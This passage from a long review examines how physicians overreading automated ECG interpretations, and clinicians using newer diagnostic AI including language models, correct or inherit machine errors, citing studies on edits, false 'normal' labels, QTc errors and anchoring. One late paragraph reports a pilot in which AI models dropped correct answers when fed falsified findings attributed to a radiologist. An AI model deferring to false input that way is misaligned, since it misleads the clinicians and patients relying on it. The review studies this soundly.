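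*Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment on this kind of effort, in which people checked suggestions from an AI system. Participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type the correct value for each error they flagged. The task was not ECG reading, but the result shows that a little extra work can make reviewers leave errors in place.

The cardiology fellows in Brno were in a similar position to overreaders, with a finished diagnosis to confirm and no patient to treat. They accepted 31% of the wrong diagnoses proposed to them, close to the 28% of false labels that Anh and colleagues' overreaders left uncorrected. The fellows had no time limit, so readers can accept errors at about that rate even when they aren't rushed. The similar rates may be a coincidence, because the fellows were less experienced than the overreaders and read ECGs that showed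 many different conditions.

A hospital could test the effect of the finished text by having some overreaders write the rhythm diagnosis themselves while the machine's statement stays visible. They could no longer just sign the draft, but the machine's statement could still influence their reading. If they still repeated about 28% of the false labels, the ease of confirming the draft would not be the problem.

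## Which machine errors do overreaders fix, and which do they leave?

Overreading physicians often delete the machine's heart attack diagnoses and often add pacemakers and long QT intervals that it left out. They may be least reliable when the machine labels a heart attack "normal", because cardiologists have signed some of those ECGs as normal too. The only correction rate measured for overreaders seems to be for false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, 72% of which cardiologists corrected in a study by Anh and colleagues. For other errors, the best evidence is a large record of physicians' edits.

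### The edits at Cedars-Sinai

Chiu and colleagues compared the machine's draft with the signed report for 159,630 ECGs from 2011 to 2023. All the drafts came from GE's Marquette 12SL program, and 104 physicians signed the reports. The physicians changed the text of 49,889 reports (31.3%) and left the rest as they were.

The researchers then searched the edited reports for 69 diagnostic terms. In this table, a report counts once for each term it contains:

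| Type of term | In the machine's draft | Deleted by physicians | Added by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | 1,133 | 659 (58.2%) | 2,195 |
| Ischemia and heart attack | 18,499 | 7,290 (39.4%) | 869 |
| Specific disease patterns | 1,813 | 682 (37.6%) | 69 |
| Premature beats | 7,181 | 2,522 (35.1%) | 1,158 |
| Abnormal rhythms | 17,555 | 4,971 (28.3%) | 6,589 |
| Conduction disorders | 16,230 | 3,972 (24.5%) | 2,183 |
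| Measurements and patterns | 18,199 | 3,979 (21.9%) | 4,721 |
| Enlarged or thickened heart chambers | 8,748 | 1,696 (19.4%) | 1,446 |
| Sinus rhythm | 25,363 | 1,245 (4.9%) | 1,619 |

Physicians deleted more than eight ischemia terms for every one they added. The term they deleted most often was "inferior infarct", a heart attack affecting the lower wall of the heart, which they removed from 1,925 reports. They added "electronic ventricular pacemaker" far more often than they deleted it, adding it to 1,826 reports and removing it from 236, which raised the number of reports with the term from 446 to 2,036. The term they added most often was "prolonged QT interval" (2,565 reports).

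The deletion percentages overstate how often physicians deleted the machine's terms, because they cover only edited reports. If a physician accepted "inferior infarct" and changed nothing else, that report is missing from the table. If the unedited reports contained ischemia terms as often as the edited ones did, physicians deleted about 12% of all the machine's ischemia terms, not 39.4%. The true figure is probably between the two, since a doubtful infarct is a common reason to edit a report.

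### What an edit can't prove

Chiu and colleagues had no reference standard to show which edits were right, so an edit may not have been a correction. They also counted any difference in the text as an edit, even a change of wording. When specialists graded machine readings for Kashou and colleagues, most of the edits they wanted were minor. If the Cedars-Sinai physicians had similar standards, most of their edits were minor too.

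Some deletions and additions may be the same diagnosis in different words. Physicians removed "atrial tracking ventricular paced rhythm" from 92.1% of the edited reports that contained it, and they may have typed "electronic ventricular pacemaker" in its place. But only about 120 reports contained the first term, so this rewording can't explain most of the 1,826 additions.

The low rates of addition also don't show that the machine rarely misses ischemia. Physicians added ischemia terms in only 0.13% of the places where the machine had not used them, but the calculation counts each report once for each of 14 ischemia terms, and most of those findings are absent from most ECGs. In an invented example, a machine reports no infarct on 1,000 ECGs, ten of which show one. If the physician notices five, the addition rate is only 0.5%, although the physician has missed half of the infarcts.

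#### Why did physicians make fewer edits over time?

Physicians edited 42.2% of the reports from 2011–12, 47.6% of those from 2015–16 and 18.4% of those from 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because the software improved. But physicians would also have made fewer edits if they had come to trust the program and checked it less carefully.

New software can't fully explain the drop in edits, because physicians became less likely to change drafts from the same version. Most ECGs in both 2015–16 and 2019–20 went through version 22 of the program. Based on the yearly figures, physicians must have edited at least 41% of version 22's drafts in the earlier period and at most 33% in the later one, whatever share of the other versions' drafts they edited. They may have been checking less, but the hospital may also have had different patients or different physicians by then. Chiu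 and colleagues could not account for physician turnover.

They also describe edits as increasing with experience, but their figures rise and then fall. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience edited 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years edited 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years edited 28.4%. The study had no reference standard, so the middle group may have been the most careful readers or just the most particular about wording.

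The habits of a few physicians could also have produced these differences. Eight physicians had read so many of the hospital's ECGs that the researchers took a random 10,000 from each, and those 80,000 still make up half the sample. They also left out physicians who had changed more than 95% of their reports. The 31.3% is therefore not the hospital's overall edit rate. Individual habits clearly mattered for pacemaker terms, of which the eight deleted 76.0% and the other physicians 51.3%.

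Edited ECGs tended to be slightly harder to read. Their average heart rate was 86 beats per minute, compared with 80 for the others, and their QRS complexes were a little longer. This fits the idea that physicians make more changes where the software makes more errors, but it doesn't show how many errors they left uncorrected.

### Rhythm errors

Many false labels of atrial fibrillation occur when extra heartbeats make the rhythm irregular, as in about half of the Swedish cases, or when P waves are too small for the software to detect. To correct the label, the overreader has to find those P waves. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians added more abnormal rhythm terms than they deleted, so they were also changing reports in which the machine had left out a rhythm.

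In a 2007 study by Davidenko and Snyder, a second review of 35,508 ECGs that physicians had already read found 219 errors in the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, or about one in every 162 ECGs. In Bae and colleagues' Korean study, only about one ECG in 600 had an uncorrected machine error about atrial fibrillation. The Korean count left out errors that physicians had introduced themselves, and repeat recordings helped keep it low, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Both rates also include all ECGs, most of which don't show atrial fibrillation or anything resembling it, so an overreader could have a very low error rate and still miss many of the difficult cases.

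*I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes a machine error that a physician reviewer missed. The machine had printed "sinus rhythm" on a hospital patient's ECG, but Smith, an emergency physician, saw atrial flutter and called the patient's doctor, who ordered a second ECG. That one probably showed atrial fibrillation. The machine again printed "sinus rhythm", and by the time Smith saw the second ECG, another physician had signed that diagnosis. Smith blames the machine's influence, which is plausible, but that physician might have made the same mistake without the printout. The rhythm on the first ECG was difficult enough that Grauer, who comments on the blog's cases, favors a different diagnosis from Smith's.

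#### Movement that looks like flutter

A patient who moves or trembles during the recording can produce regular waves that resemble atrial flutter. Katoh and colleagues list misread noise among the main causes of wrong machine diagnoses. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, major disturbances of this kind accounted for 10% of the false labels.

No one seems to have published a count of how often overreaders correct this error. A primary reader can ask the patient to lie still and record another ECG, but an overreader must recognize the disturbance from the original tracing, for example by finding normal P waves in a lead that the movement affected less.

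#### Pacemakers

The evidence on pacemakers is more encouraging. Software often misses the pacemaker's pulses, and physicians change many of the resulting reports. In Poon and colleagues' study, cardiologists revised about three-quarters of the rhythm readings from patients with pacemakers. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians deleted "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" from 90.3% of the edited reports that contained it.

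Overreaders can notice this error because the pulses are sometimes visible on the tracing, the heartbeats that follow them have an unusual shape, and an earlier report may mention the pacemaker. Many of the 1,826 added pacemaker statements were therefore probably correct, but neither study shows how many paced ECGs still lacked the right statement after the overread.

### Long QT intervals that the machine doesn't mention

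The QT interval gets shorter as the heart beats faster, so ECG machines print a value corrected for heart rate, the QTc. They may also print "prolonged QT interval", but a program can measure a long QTc and still omit this statement. Garg and Lehmann (2013) described this in *Prolonged QT interval diagnosis suppression by a widely used computerized ECG analysis system*, and *How to measure a QT interval* gives a similar warning about some automatic reporting systems.

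An overreader can easily miss a suppressed diagnosis by reading only the diagnostic statements. Overreaders who also look at the measurements will see the long QTc and may add the missing diagnosis, as the Cedars-Sinai physicians perhaps did. But the machine's measurement may also be wrong.

*Prevalence and predictors of false positive QTc prolongation by the automated measurement* (Alqarawi and Allwaim, 2024) checked 567 consecutive ECGs at a hospital in Riyadh that used the same GE program. A trained physician measured each QT interval by hand. The study defined a long QTc as at least 470 milliseconds in men and 480 in women. The machine measured a long QTc in 78 ECGs, but the physician confirmed only 25 of them (32%). The machine also missed four of the 29 ECGs in which the physician measured a long QTc.

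The program left out the words "prolonged QT" in about three-quarters of the cases that Alqarawi and Allwaim examined for suppression. (They report both 39 and 40 suppressed diagnoses.) About the same share of long QT measurements were false whether or not the program printed the words, so suppression didn't selectively remove false alarms.

This casts doubt on "prolonged QT interval", the statement physicians at Cedars-Sinai added most often. If they added it because the printout showed a long QTc, and the measurements were as unreliable as in Riyadh, about 1,700 of the 2,565 additions were wrong. In those cases, physicians would have overruled the machine's statement but repeated its measurement error. If they measured the interval by hand, most of the additions were probably right. Chiu and colleagues' data don't show which method they used.

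The machine's QTc can also be far too low. *Man versus machine?* (Tran, Brunnquell and colleagues, 2019) describes a 26-year-old woman with anorexia nervosa and a dangerously low potassium level. The machine gave her QTc as 485 milliseconds, which is slightly long, but the physicians measured an extremely long 657.

Alqarawi and Allwaim quote American guidance that it is "essential" to visually check any QT prolongation the computer reports. A physician who follows it exactly would catch many false alarms, but would have no special reason to check an interval the computer had not reported as prolonged.

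### Heart attacks that the machine misses

Most of the physicians' changes to ischemia terms at Cedars-Sinai were deletions. That is reassuring only if the software reports too many heart attacks and misses few. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues, 2021), however, cites a study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital. The software recognized only 58 of the 100 that showed an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack that raises the ST segment beyond set limits. It gave no false alarms on the other 100.

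When the software missed a heart attack, it most often printed "data quality prohibits interpretation" or "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". Both messages should prompt a physician to look at the tracing. A "normal" label gives no such prompt, so it is a good test of omission errors.

People can also be wrong when they see signs of a heart attack that the software doesn't. Iftikhar and colleagues studied 1,464 patients in Northern Ireland whom paramedics had referred for an emergency procedure to open a blocked artery. Specialist nurses had assessed the referrals, and the hospital had declined them all. In 292 patients, the nurses' ECG interpretations suggested a heart attack and the software's did not, but none of the 1,464 had an acute STEMI. The nurses were deciding on referrals, not signing reports, and the study left out every patient the hospital accepted, so it can't show how well they corrected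 the software overall.

### Can a physician trust the label "normal"?

Emergency physicians have to keep stopping other work to look at new patients' ECGs. These interruptions can cause mistakes, so several research groups have asked whether ECGs that the machine labels normal could wait.

*Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms* (Hughes, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) used 855 ECGs collected at the University of North Carolina. Deutsch and colleagues ran a larger study in Massachusetts that included ECGs labeled "otherwise normal", such as those whose only abnormality was a slow heartbeat. *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) covered ECGs from a Canadian hospital. All three studies used the Marquette program.

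| Study | ECGs the machine called normal | Cardiologist disagreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | 13 (5.9%) | One of two emergency physicians would have given one patient a bed immediately |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | 74 (3.3%) | No patient had a final diagnosis of a heart attack |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | 14 (1.3%) | Emergency care changed for three patients |

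Hughes and colleagues concluded that physicians might safely stop reviewing these ECGs. The one patient they identified as needing a bed went home and had a normal stress test the next day, according to REBEL EM's *Triage ECGs*. Deutsch and colleagues more cautiously proposed that physicians could wait to review the ECG until they saw the patient.

Hughes and colleagues could easily have missed a dangerous error, for the same reason as Poon and colleagues. The emergency physicians reviewed only the 13 ECGs on which the cardiologist had disagreed with the machine, and the original readers could see the machine's interpretation, as REBEL EM points out.

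Deutsch and colleagues also treated the cardiologist's agreement as proof that the machine was right, but they checked the patients' diagnoses too. None of the 2,275 patients left with a diagnosis of a heart attack or another acute blockage in the heart's arteries, which is much better evidence of safety than the cardiologists' agreement. But the researchers did not follow the 98.6% of patients who were not admitted after their visit, so they would have missed a heart attack that went unrecognized until the patient returned the next day.

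#### One in 1,000 labels, or one in 20 heart attacks

Litell, Meyers and Smith argued in a 2019 editorial that studies like Hughes and colleagues' were far too small. Meyers, in *A man in his early 40s with chest pain a “normal ECG”*, reproduces their estimate for their own hospital. In a typical year, its emergency department recorded about 24,000 ECGs, and the machine labeled about 4,800 of them normal. About 100 patients had a heart attack with a blocked artery, roughly 60 with clear ST elevation and 40 without. Litell and colleagues estimated that the machine would label the ECGs of five of those 40 patients normal.

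Five false labels among 4,800 is about one in 1,000, which makes the label look very reliable. But those five patients are 5% of those with a blocked artery, and a hospital might not accept delaying treatment for one such patient in 20. Much of the disagreement about the label comes from people using different rates.

The "five" is only the editorial's estimate, but the triage studies are compatible with it. If one in 1,000 ECGs labeled normal came from a patient with a blocked artery, a sample of 222 would include no such cases about 80% of the time, and a sample of 2,275 would include none about 10% of the time.

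Starting with patients who had heart attacks gives a more direct figure. McLaren's *Four patients with chest pain and ‘normal’ ECG* describes a study of 394 patients in whom emergency treatment for a suspected STEMI had revealed a newly blocked or narrowed artery. The machine had labeled the first ECG "normal" or "otherwise normal" in 16 of them (4.1%), close to the editorial's 5%. Kusterbeck's *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* reports that the patients came from two urban emergency departments over seven years. McLaren thinks the true share is higher because the study left out patients whom the hospital had not treated as having a STEMI, and their ECGs tend to show subtler changes.

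The software can label a tracing "normal" even when its own measurements contradict that label. In the case Meyers describes, it measured enough ST elevation in two leads to meet the STEMI criteria for the patient, a man in his early 40s, but still printed "normal". The paramedic and the emergency physician looked at the tracing anyway and sent him for treatment, which confirmed a blocked artery.

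#### How many do emergency physicians catch?

Emergency physicians recognized six of the 16 falsely labeled ECGs in McLaren's study when they first saw them. Those six patients reached the treatment room after an average of 80 minutes, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. Early recognition probably explains much of the difference, but the six may also have had clearer ECGs or more severe symptoms.

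The other ten show that required review leaves many false "normal" labels uncorrected. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these errors overreaders inherited from the machine.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how long the review takes. By the editorial's estimate, physicians must look at about 960 "normal" ECGs to see one from a patient with a blocked artery. If they recognize six in 16, they must look at about 2,560 for each one they catch. Grauer, commenting on McLaren's four examples, reports recognizing in less than five seconds that each patient needed urgent treatment. At five seconds each, 2,560 ECGs would take about three and a half hours, not counting the disruption to other work. But Grauer was commenting on a post about heart attacks labeled "normal" and had good reason to look for one, so other physicians might need longer.

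### When the cardiologist signs "normal" too

The cardiologist's later review doesn't reliably correct the false label. McLaren's first example is a patient whose ECG showed subtle signs of a blocked artery at the front of the heart. The machine labeled it normal, and so did the cardiologist. Both did the same with a second ECG an hour later. The treating physicians acted on a blood test and the patient's continuing symptoms, and found the artery completely blocked.

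In the second example, the cardiologist signed two ECGs as "otherwise normal", although an artery was 99% blocked. In the third, the cardiologist improved the reading by changing "normal" to "inferior injury". McLaren chose these examples for teaching, so they can't show how often overreaders correct errors. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog (2024) reports that, in the full study, the final reading "often" confirmed the false normal labels, but gives no count.

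Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues' study generally supports the label but contains a similar case. In *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG. Wait for troponin?*, McLaren reports that the emergency physician noticed ST elevation on the ECG of a 68-year-old woman with chest pain, but the cardiologist read her first ECG as "normal". She had emergency treatment after blood tests showed heart damage, and her final diagnosis was STEMI.

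Part of this disagreement is about what an overreader should look for. An artery can be blocked without raising the ST segment enough to meet the STEMI criteria, and Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues considered the woman's diagnosis contentious for that reason. A cardiologist is right to say that such an ECG does not meet the criteria, but signing it as "normal" makes a further claim and removes a reason to look again.

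A cardiologist can also reject the machine's label without giving the diagnosis the patient needs. McLaren describes a 50-year-old with an hour of chest pain whose ECG the machine labeled normal. The emergency physician recognized a blocked artery and arranged treatment, but the cardiologist's report mentioned only a nonspecific "ST and T wave abnormality". Chiu and colleagues would have counted that report as edited.

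Smith, Meyers and McLaren have a strong stake in this debate, because their blog promotes the Queen of Hearts, an AI program they present as far superior to conventional software. Others have also reported false normal labels, including Herzog and Scavelli (2024), in *Obstructive myocardial infarction with normal automated ECG interpretation*. Many of the tracings seem to contain usable signs. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (2025), an AI program detected a blocked artery on 29 of 37 first ECGs that conventional software had called normal. But the researchers had selected patients with proven blockages, so the result doesn't show how often the program would raise false alarms on ECGs that really are normal.

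McLaren and colleagues published all of their ECGs that were falsely labeled "normal" in an online supplement. Researchers could mix these with normal tracings and show them to cardiologists, half with the label visible and half with it hidden, to measure how many of these heart attacks overreaders miss because of the label.

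## Does the same pattern appear when people review newer AI?

In medicine, people who review newer AI also leave most of its errors in place. In two 2026 studies of real AI errors, pathologists corrected 22% and physicians in dermatology corrected 34%. Physicians in everyday practice corrected a larger share of false atrial fibrillation labels. But many of the uncorrected errors would have happened without the AI, and in both studies the AI was right more often than the people using it. It is much less clear whether these results apply to AI-written text, code or plans.

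### Mammograms with made-up suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had made them up. For each mammogram, the radiologist chose a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was right on all of the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong on 12 of the other 40. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

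| Radiologists | Correct category, given a correct suggestion | Correct category, given a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As in Brno, experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. This is better evidence that expertise protects readers from wrong suggestions, because the Brno experiment compared only junior doctors. Even so, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

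The drops of 60 and 37 percentage points, like those in Brno, partly reflect the loss of help from correct suggestions. The researchers had not tested the radiologists without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade news site, so the drops can't show how many errors the radiologists took from the AI.

The suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, far more often than those of AI products in clinical use. The high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the effect, since radiologists who noticed frequent mistakes should have become more suspicious. The bigger problem is that invented mistakes can fall on easy images, as in Brno. The radiologists also knew that no patient's care depended on their answers.

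#### Cancers that the AI missed

*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an eye-tracking study that did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Readers missed about 61% of these cancers with the AI and would have missed about 29% without it. So roughly half of the misses were omission errors inherited from the AI, close to the share in Tsai and colleagues' trial with residents. This estimate is rough because medians can't be subtracted exactly, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

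AI can mislead readers in this way and still improve screening overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. If they had missed many cancers because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have been found between screenings. But that rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence of safety because the rate doesn't depend on whether the reader agreed with the machine.

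### Pathologists and an AI that was rarely wrong

PulmoFoundation is an AI system that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, four weeks apart. The pathologists saw the AI's answer one of the two times, with the order assigned at random.

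Three of the four tasks had two possible answers. The pathologists judged whether a tumor had started in the lung or spread there, whether tissue removed during surgery was benign or malignant, and which of two common types of lung cancer a patient had. In the fourth task, they chose which of five organs a tumor had come from.

The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings (2.3%). Each of the eight pathologists read every case, so those 120 readings came from only 15 cases. This table shows how the pathologists did on them:

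| Diagnosis without the AI's answer | Right with the AI's wrong answer | Wrong with the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right (34 readings) | 22 | 12 |
| Wrong (86 readings) | 4 | 82 |

The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings, a correction rate of 22%. The same pathologists had been right in only 34 of the 120 (28%) without seeing the AI's answer, so the low correction rate is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems. Showing them the wrong answer lowered their accuracy by about 7 percentage points, close to the drop of about 8 points that wrong machine readings caused among ECG readers in Tsai and colleagues' trial and in Brno.

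#### Why were so few of the errors inherited?

In 93 readings, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. The pathologist had been right without the AI in only 12 of these (13%) and already wrong in the other 81. When residents accepted a wrong computer reading of an ECG, the error came from the computer about half the time.

The 13% may be too low, because a pathologist who was already wrong can still inherit an error by switching to a different wrong answer from the AI. That couldn't happen in the tasks with two possible answers, where only one answer was wrong. In those tasks, nine of the 45 matches (20%) were changes from a correct diagnosis. But in the task with five organs, a pathologist might have wrongly chosen the breast when reading alone and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This task accounts for 45 of the 81 matches in which the pathologist had already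 been wrong. Depending on how many of those 45 were such switches, the inherited share for the whole trial could be anywhere from 13% to 61%.

The pathologists also had few correct diagnoses to lose. Tsai and colleagues' residents were about as accurate unaided on findings the machine got wrong as on those it got right. The pathologists were right 83% of the time overall but only 28% of the time on the cases that misled the AI. Thirteen of the 15 cases were in the third of the sample that the pathologists had found hardest when working alone. (This overstates the pattern a little, because the same readings define which cases were hard and show how the pathologists did on them.)

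Of the 34 readings the pathologists got right unaided, they got 12 (35%) wrong after seeing the AI's wrong answer. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. With only 15 cases, one or two unusually persuasive AI errors could also have had a large effect.

#### More errors than the AI alone

The pathologists were right 83.2% of the time without the AI and 91.7% with it. Guo and colleagues reasonably emphasize this improvement, but the AI alone was right 97.7% of the time. The pathologists made 438 wrong diagnoses when they could see the AI's answer, and the AI was right in 344 of those readings.

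Compared with the AI's answers, the pathologists removed 26 errors and added 344. In the formula for the final error rate, c is 21.7% and s is 6.7%, so a reviewer with these rates improves on the machine only if it is wrong more than about 24% of the time. As in Tsai and colleagues' trial, s would probably be lower if the readers were editing a draft instead of making their own diagnoses.

### Do better machines weaken the check?

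The Swedish correction rate may have been low because better software leaves mostly subtle errors for people to find. The PulmoFoundation trial fits this explanation, since pathologists reading alone also misread most of the cases the AI got wrong.

People may also check less because they have come to trust the machine. The trial can't test this because the pathologists worked with only one AI. Researchers could test it by giving one group a long run of correct answers and another a mixture of right and wrong ones, then showing both groups the same wrong answers. If the first group corrected fewer of these errors, trust would be part of the cause.

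Reviewers could also lose skill through lack of practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose hospitals had introduced AI that helps find precancerous growths called adenomas. In colonoscopies without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the drop is only tentative evidence of lost skill. If the loss is real, it could make reviewers worse at catching the AI's errors.

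Comparing better ECG-reading machines with older ones would require physicians to review the output of both. Smith and colleagues' study of the neural network Cardiologs can't show how many of the network's errors a physician would catch, because the physicians had seen only the conventional program's readings.

#### When the total still improves

A lower correction rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong reports. In the earlier invented example, an old machine is wrong on 10% of ECGs. The reader corrects 70% of its errors and spoils 2% of its correct readings, which leaves 48 wrong reports per 1,000. Suppose the hospital buys a better machine, but the reader corrects only 30% of its errors and still spoils 2% of its correct readings:

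| New machine's error rate | Machine errors left in place, per 1,000 | Errors added by the reader | Total wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| 4% | 28 | 19 | 47 |
| 2% | 14 | 20 | 34 |

Halving the machine's error rate makes the final reports slightly worse, because the fall in the correction rate outweighs the improvement in the machine. Cutting it to 2% makes them much better. If s stays the same, the total improves when

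new e / old e < (1 − old c − s) / (1 − new c − s)

Here the right-hand side is 0.28 / 0.68, or about 41%, so the new machine must be wrong on fewer than about 4.1% of ECGs. If the reader stopped correcting errors altogether, the total would still improve as long as the machine was wrong on fewer than about 2.9%.

In the last row of the table, the reader corrects six errors and adds about 20. The hospital has fewer wrong reports than before, but it would have even fewer if it used the new machine's readings unchanged.

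### Estimates that move towards the machine's

Some AI systems give a number instead of a diagnosis, and a reviewer can move partway toward a wrong number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, they did half of the images under time pressure.

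The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. But about 7% of the time, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate. Experts didn't do this more often under time pressure, but the wrong estimates they switched to were further from the truth.

The researchers also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has been shown. A common measure is the weight of advice:

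weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight measures how far an expert moves from their first estimate toward the AI's. It is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert adopts its estimate. If an expert first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure.

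Moving halfway towards the machine's estimate can help, because the average of two independent, equally reliable estimates is usually better than either. It becomes harmful when the machine is badly wrong. For the woman with anorexia, a physician who moved halfway from the correct QTc of 657 milliseconds to the machine's 485 would report 571, which is 86 milliseconds too low, even though the physician had rejected the machine's value.

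More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Similarly, in Brno, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. All the experts made their unaided estimates first, so practice and ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes.

### Wrong advice from language models

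Language models can support a wrong diagnosis with fluent arguments and references, while an ECG machine prints only a few words. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

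One group of physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second averaged 73.3%. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the effect on those cases may have been about twice as large.

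As in the mammography experiment, the comparison group received correct advice, so the difference between the groups includes the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. Wrong advice still misled physicians who had 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

A similar trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers derived the case ratings from three other language models, so a red light gave physicians a second machine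 opinion as well as a reason to be careful. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better advice rather than closer checking.

#### Errors that the model made by itself

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors that a language model had actually made. They built CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them in its answers. In the experiment, 46 physicians in dermatology, most of them fully trained, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question first, then saw CORA's answer and citations and could change their own answer.

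The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 decisions. The published counts show what happened in those cases:

| Physician's first answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (48 decisions) | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong (44 decisions) | 0 | 44 |

CORA's wrong answers lowered the physicians' accuracy on these questions from 52% to 34%, a larger loss than in the pathology trial. Physicians who started with the right answer changed it 35% of the time, the same share as the pathologists. The match is probably a coincidence, because both figures come from fewer than 50 cases. About 28% of the final errors were changes from a right answer. The share of errors that came from CORA may be higher, since some physicians could have switched from one wrong answer to another. Asking physicians to answer first may also have made them less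 likely to follow CORA.

Citations seemed to make wrong answers more convincing. Physicians whose first answer was correct kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that none did. But the researchers didn't randomly assign supporting citations. Physicians who already found CORA's answer plausible may have judged its citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

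Showing the reasoning behind an answer may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading model answers hindered physicians, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. But the estimates were extremely imprecise, so a moderate benefit remains possible. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations also didn't eliminate the harm from biased AI advice.

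#### Correct advice that physicians didn't use

CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better on average if they had always copied it. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. In 61 of these they started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's, and in the other six they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

An earlier trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* found a much larger gap between physicians using AI and the AI alone. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' performance, but *AI Consilium* reports that physicians using AI did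 not clearly outperform the AI alone. Like the junior doctors who made major errors on ECGs that the software had read well, these physicians apparently had trouble telling good advice from bad.

#### Is this specific to people reviewing machines?

People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

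Replacing the human reviewer with an AI might not solve the problem. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, had AI models answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. The highest-tier model they tested abandoned a correct answer in one of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, but in ten of 13 when the researchers attributed it to a radiologist. The two conditions also differed in how the finding was worded and delivered, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the gap. This was a pilot with 20 questions, too few for a reliable error rate.

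### Where does the 26% come from?

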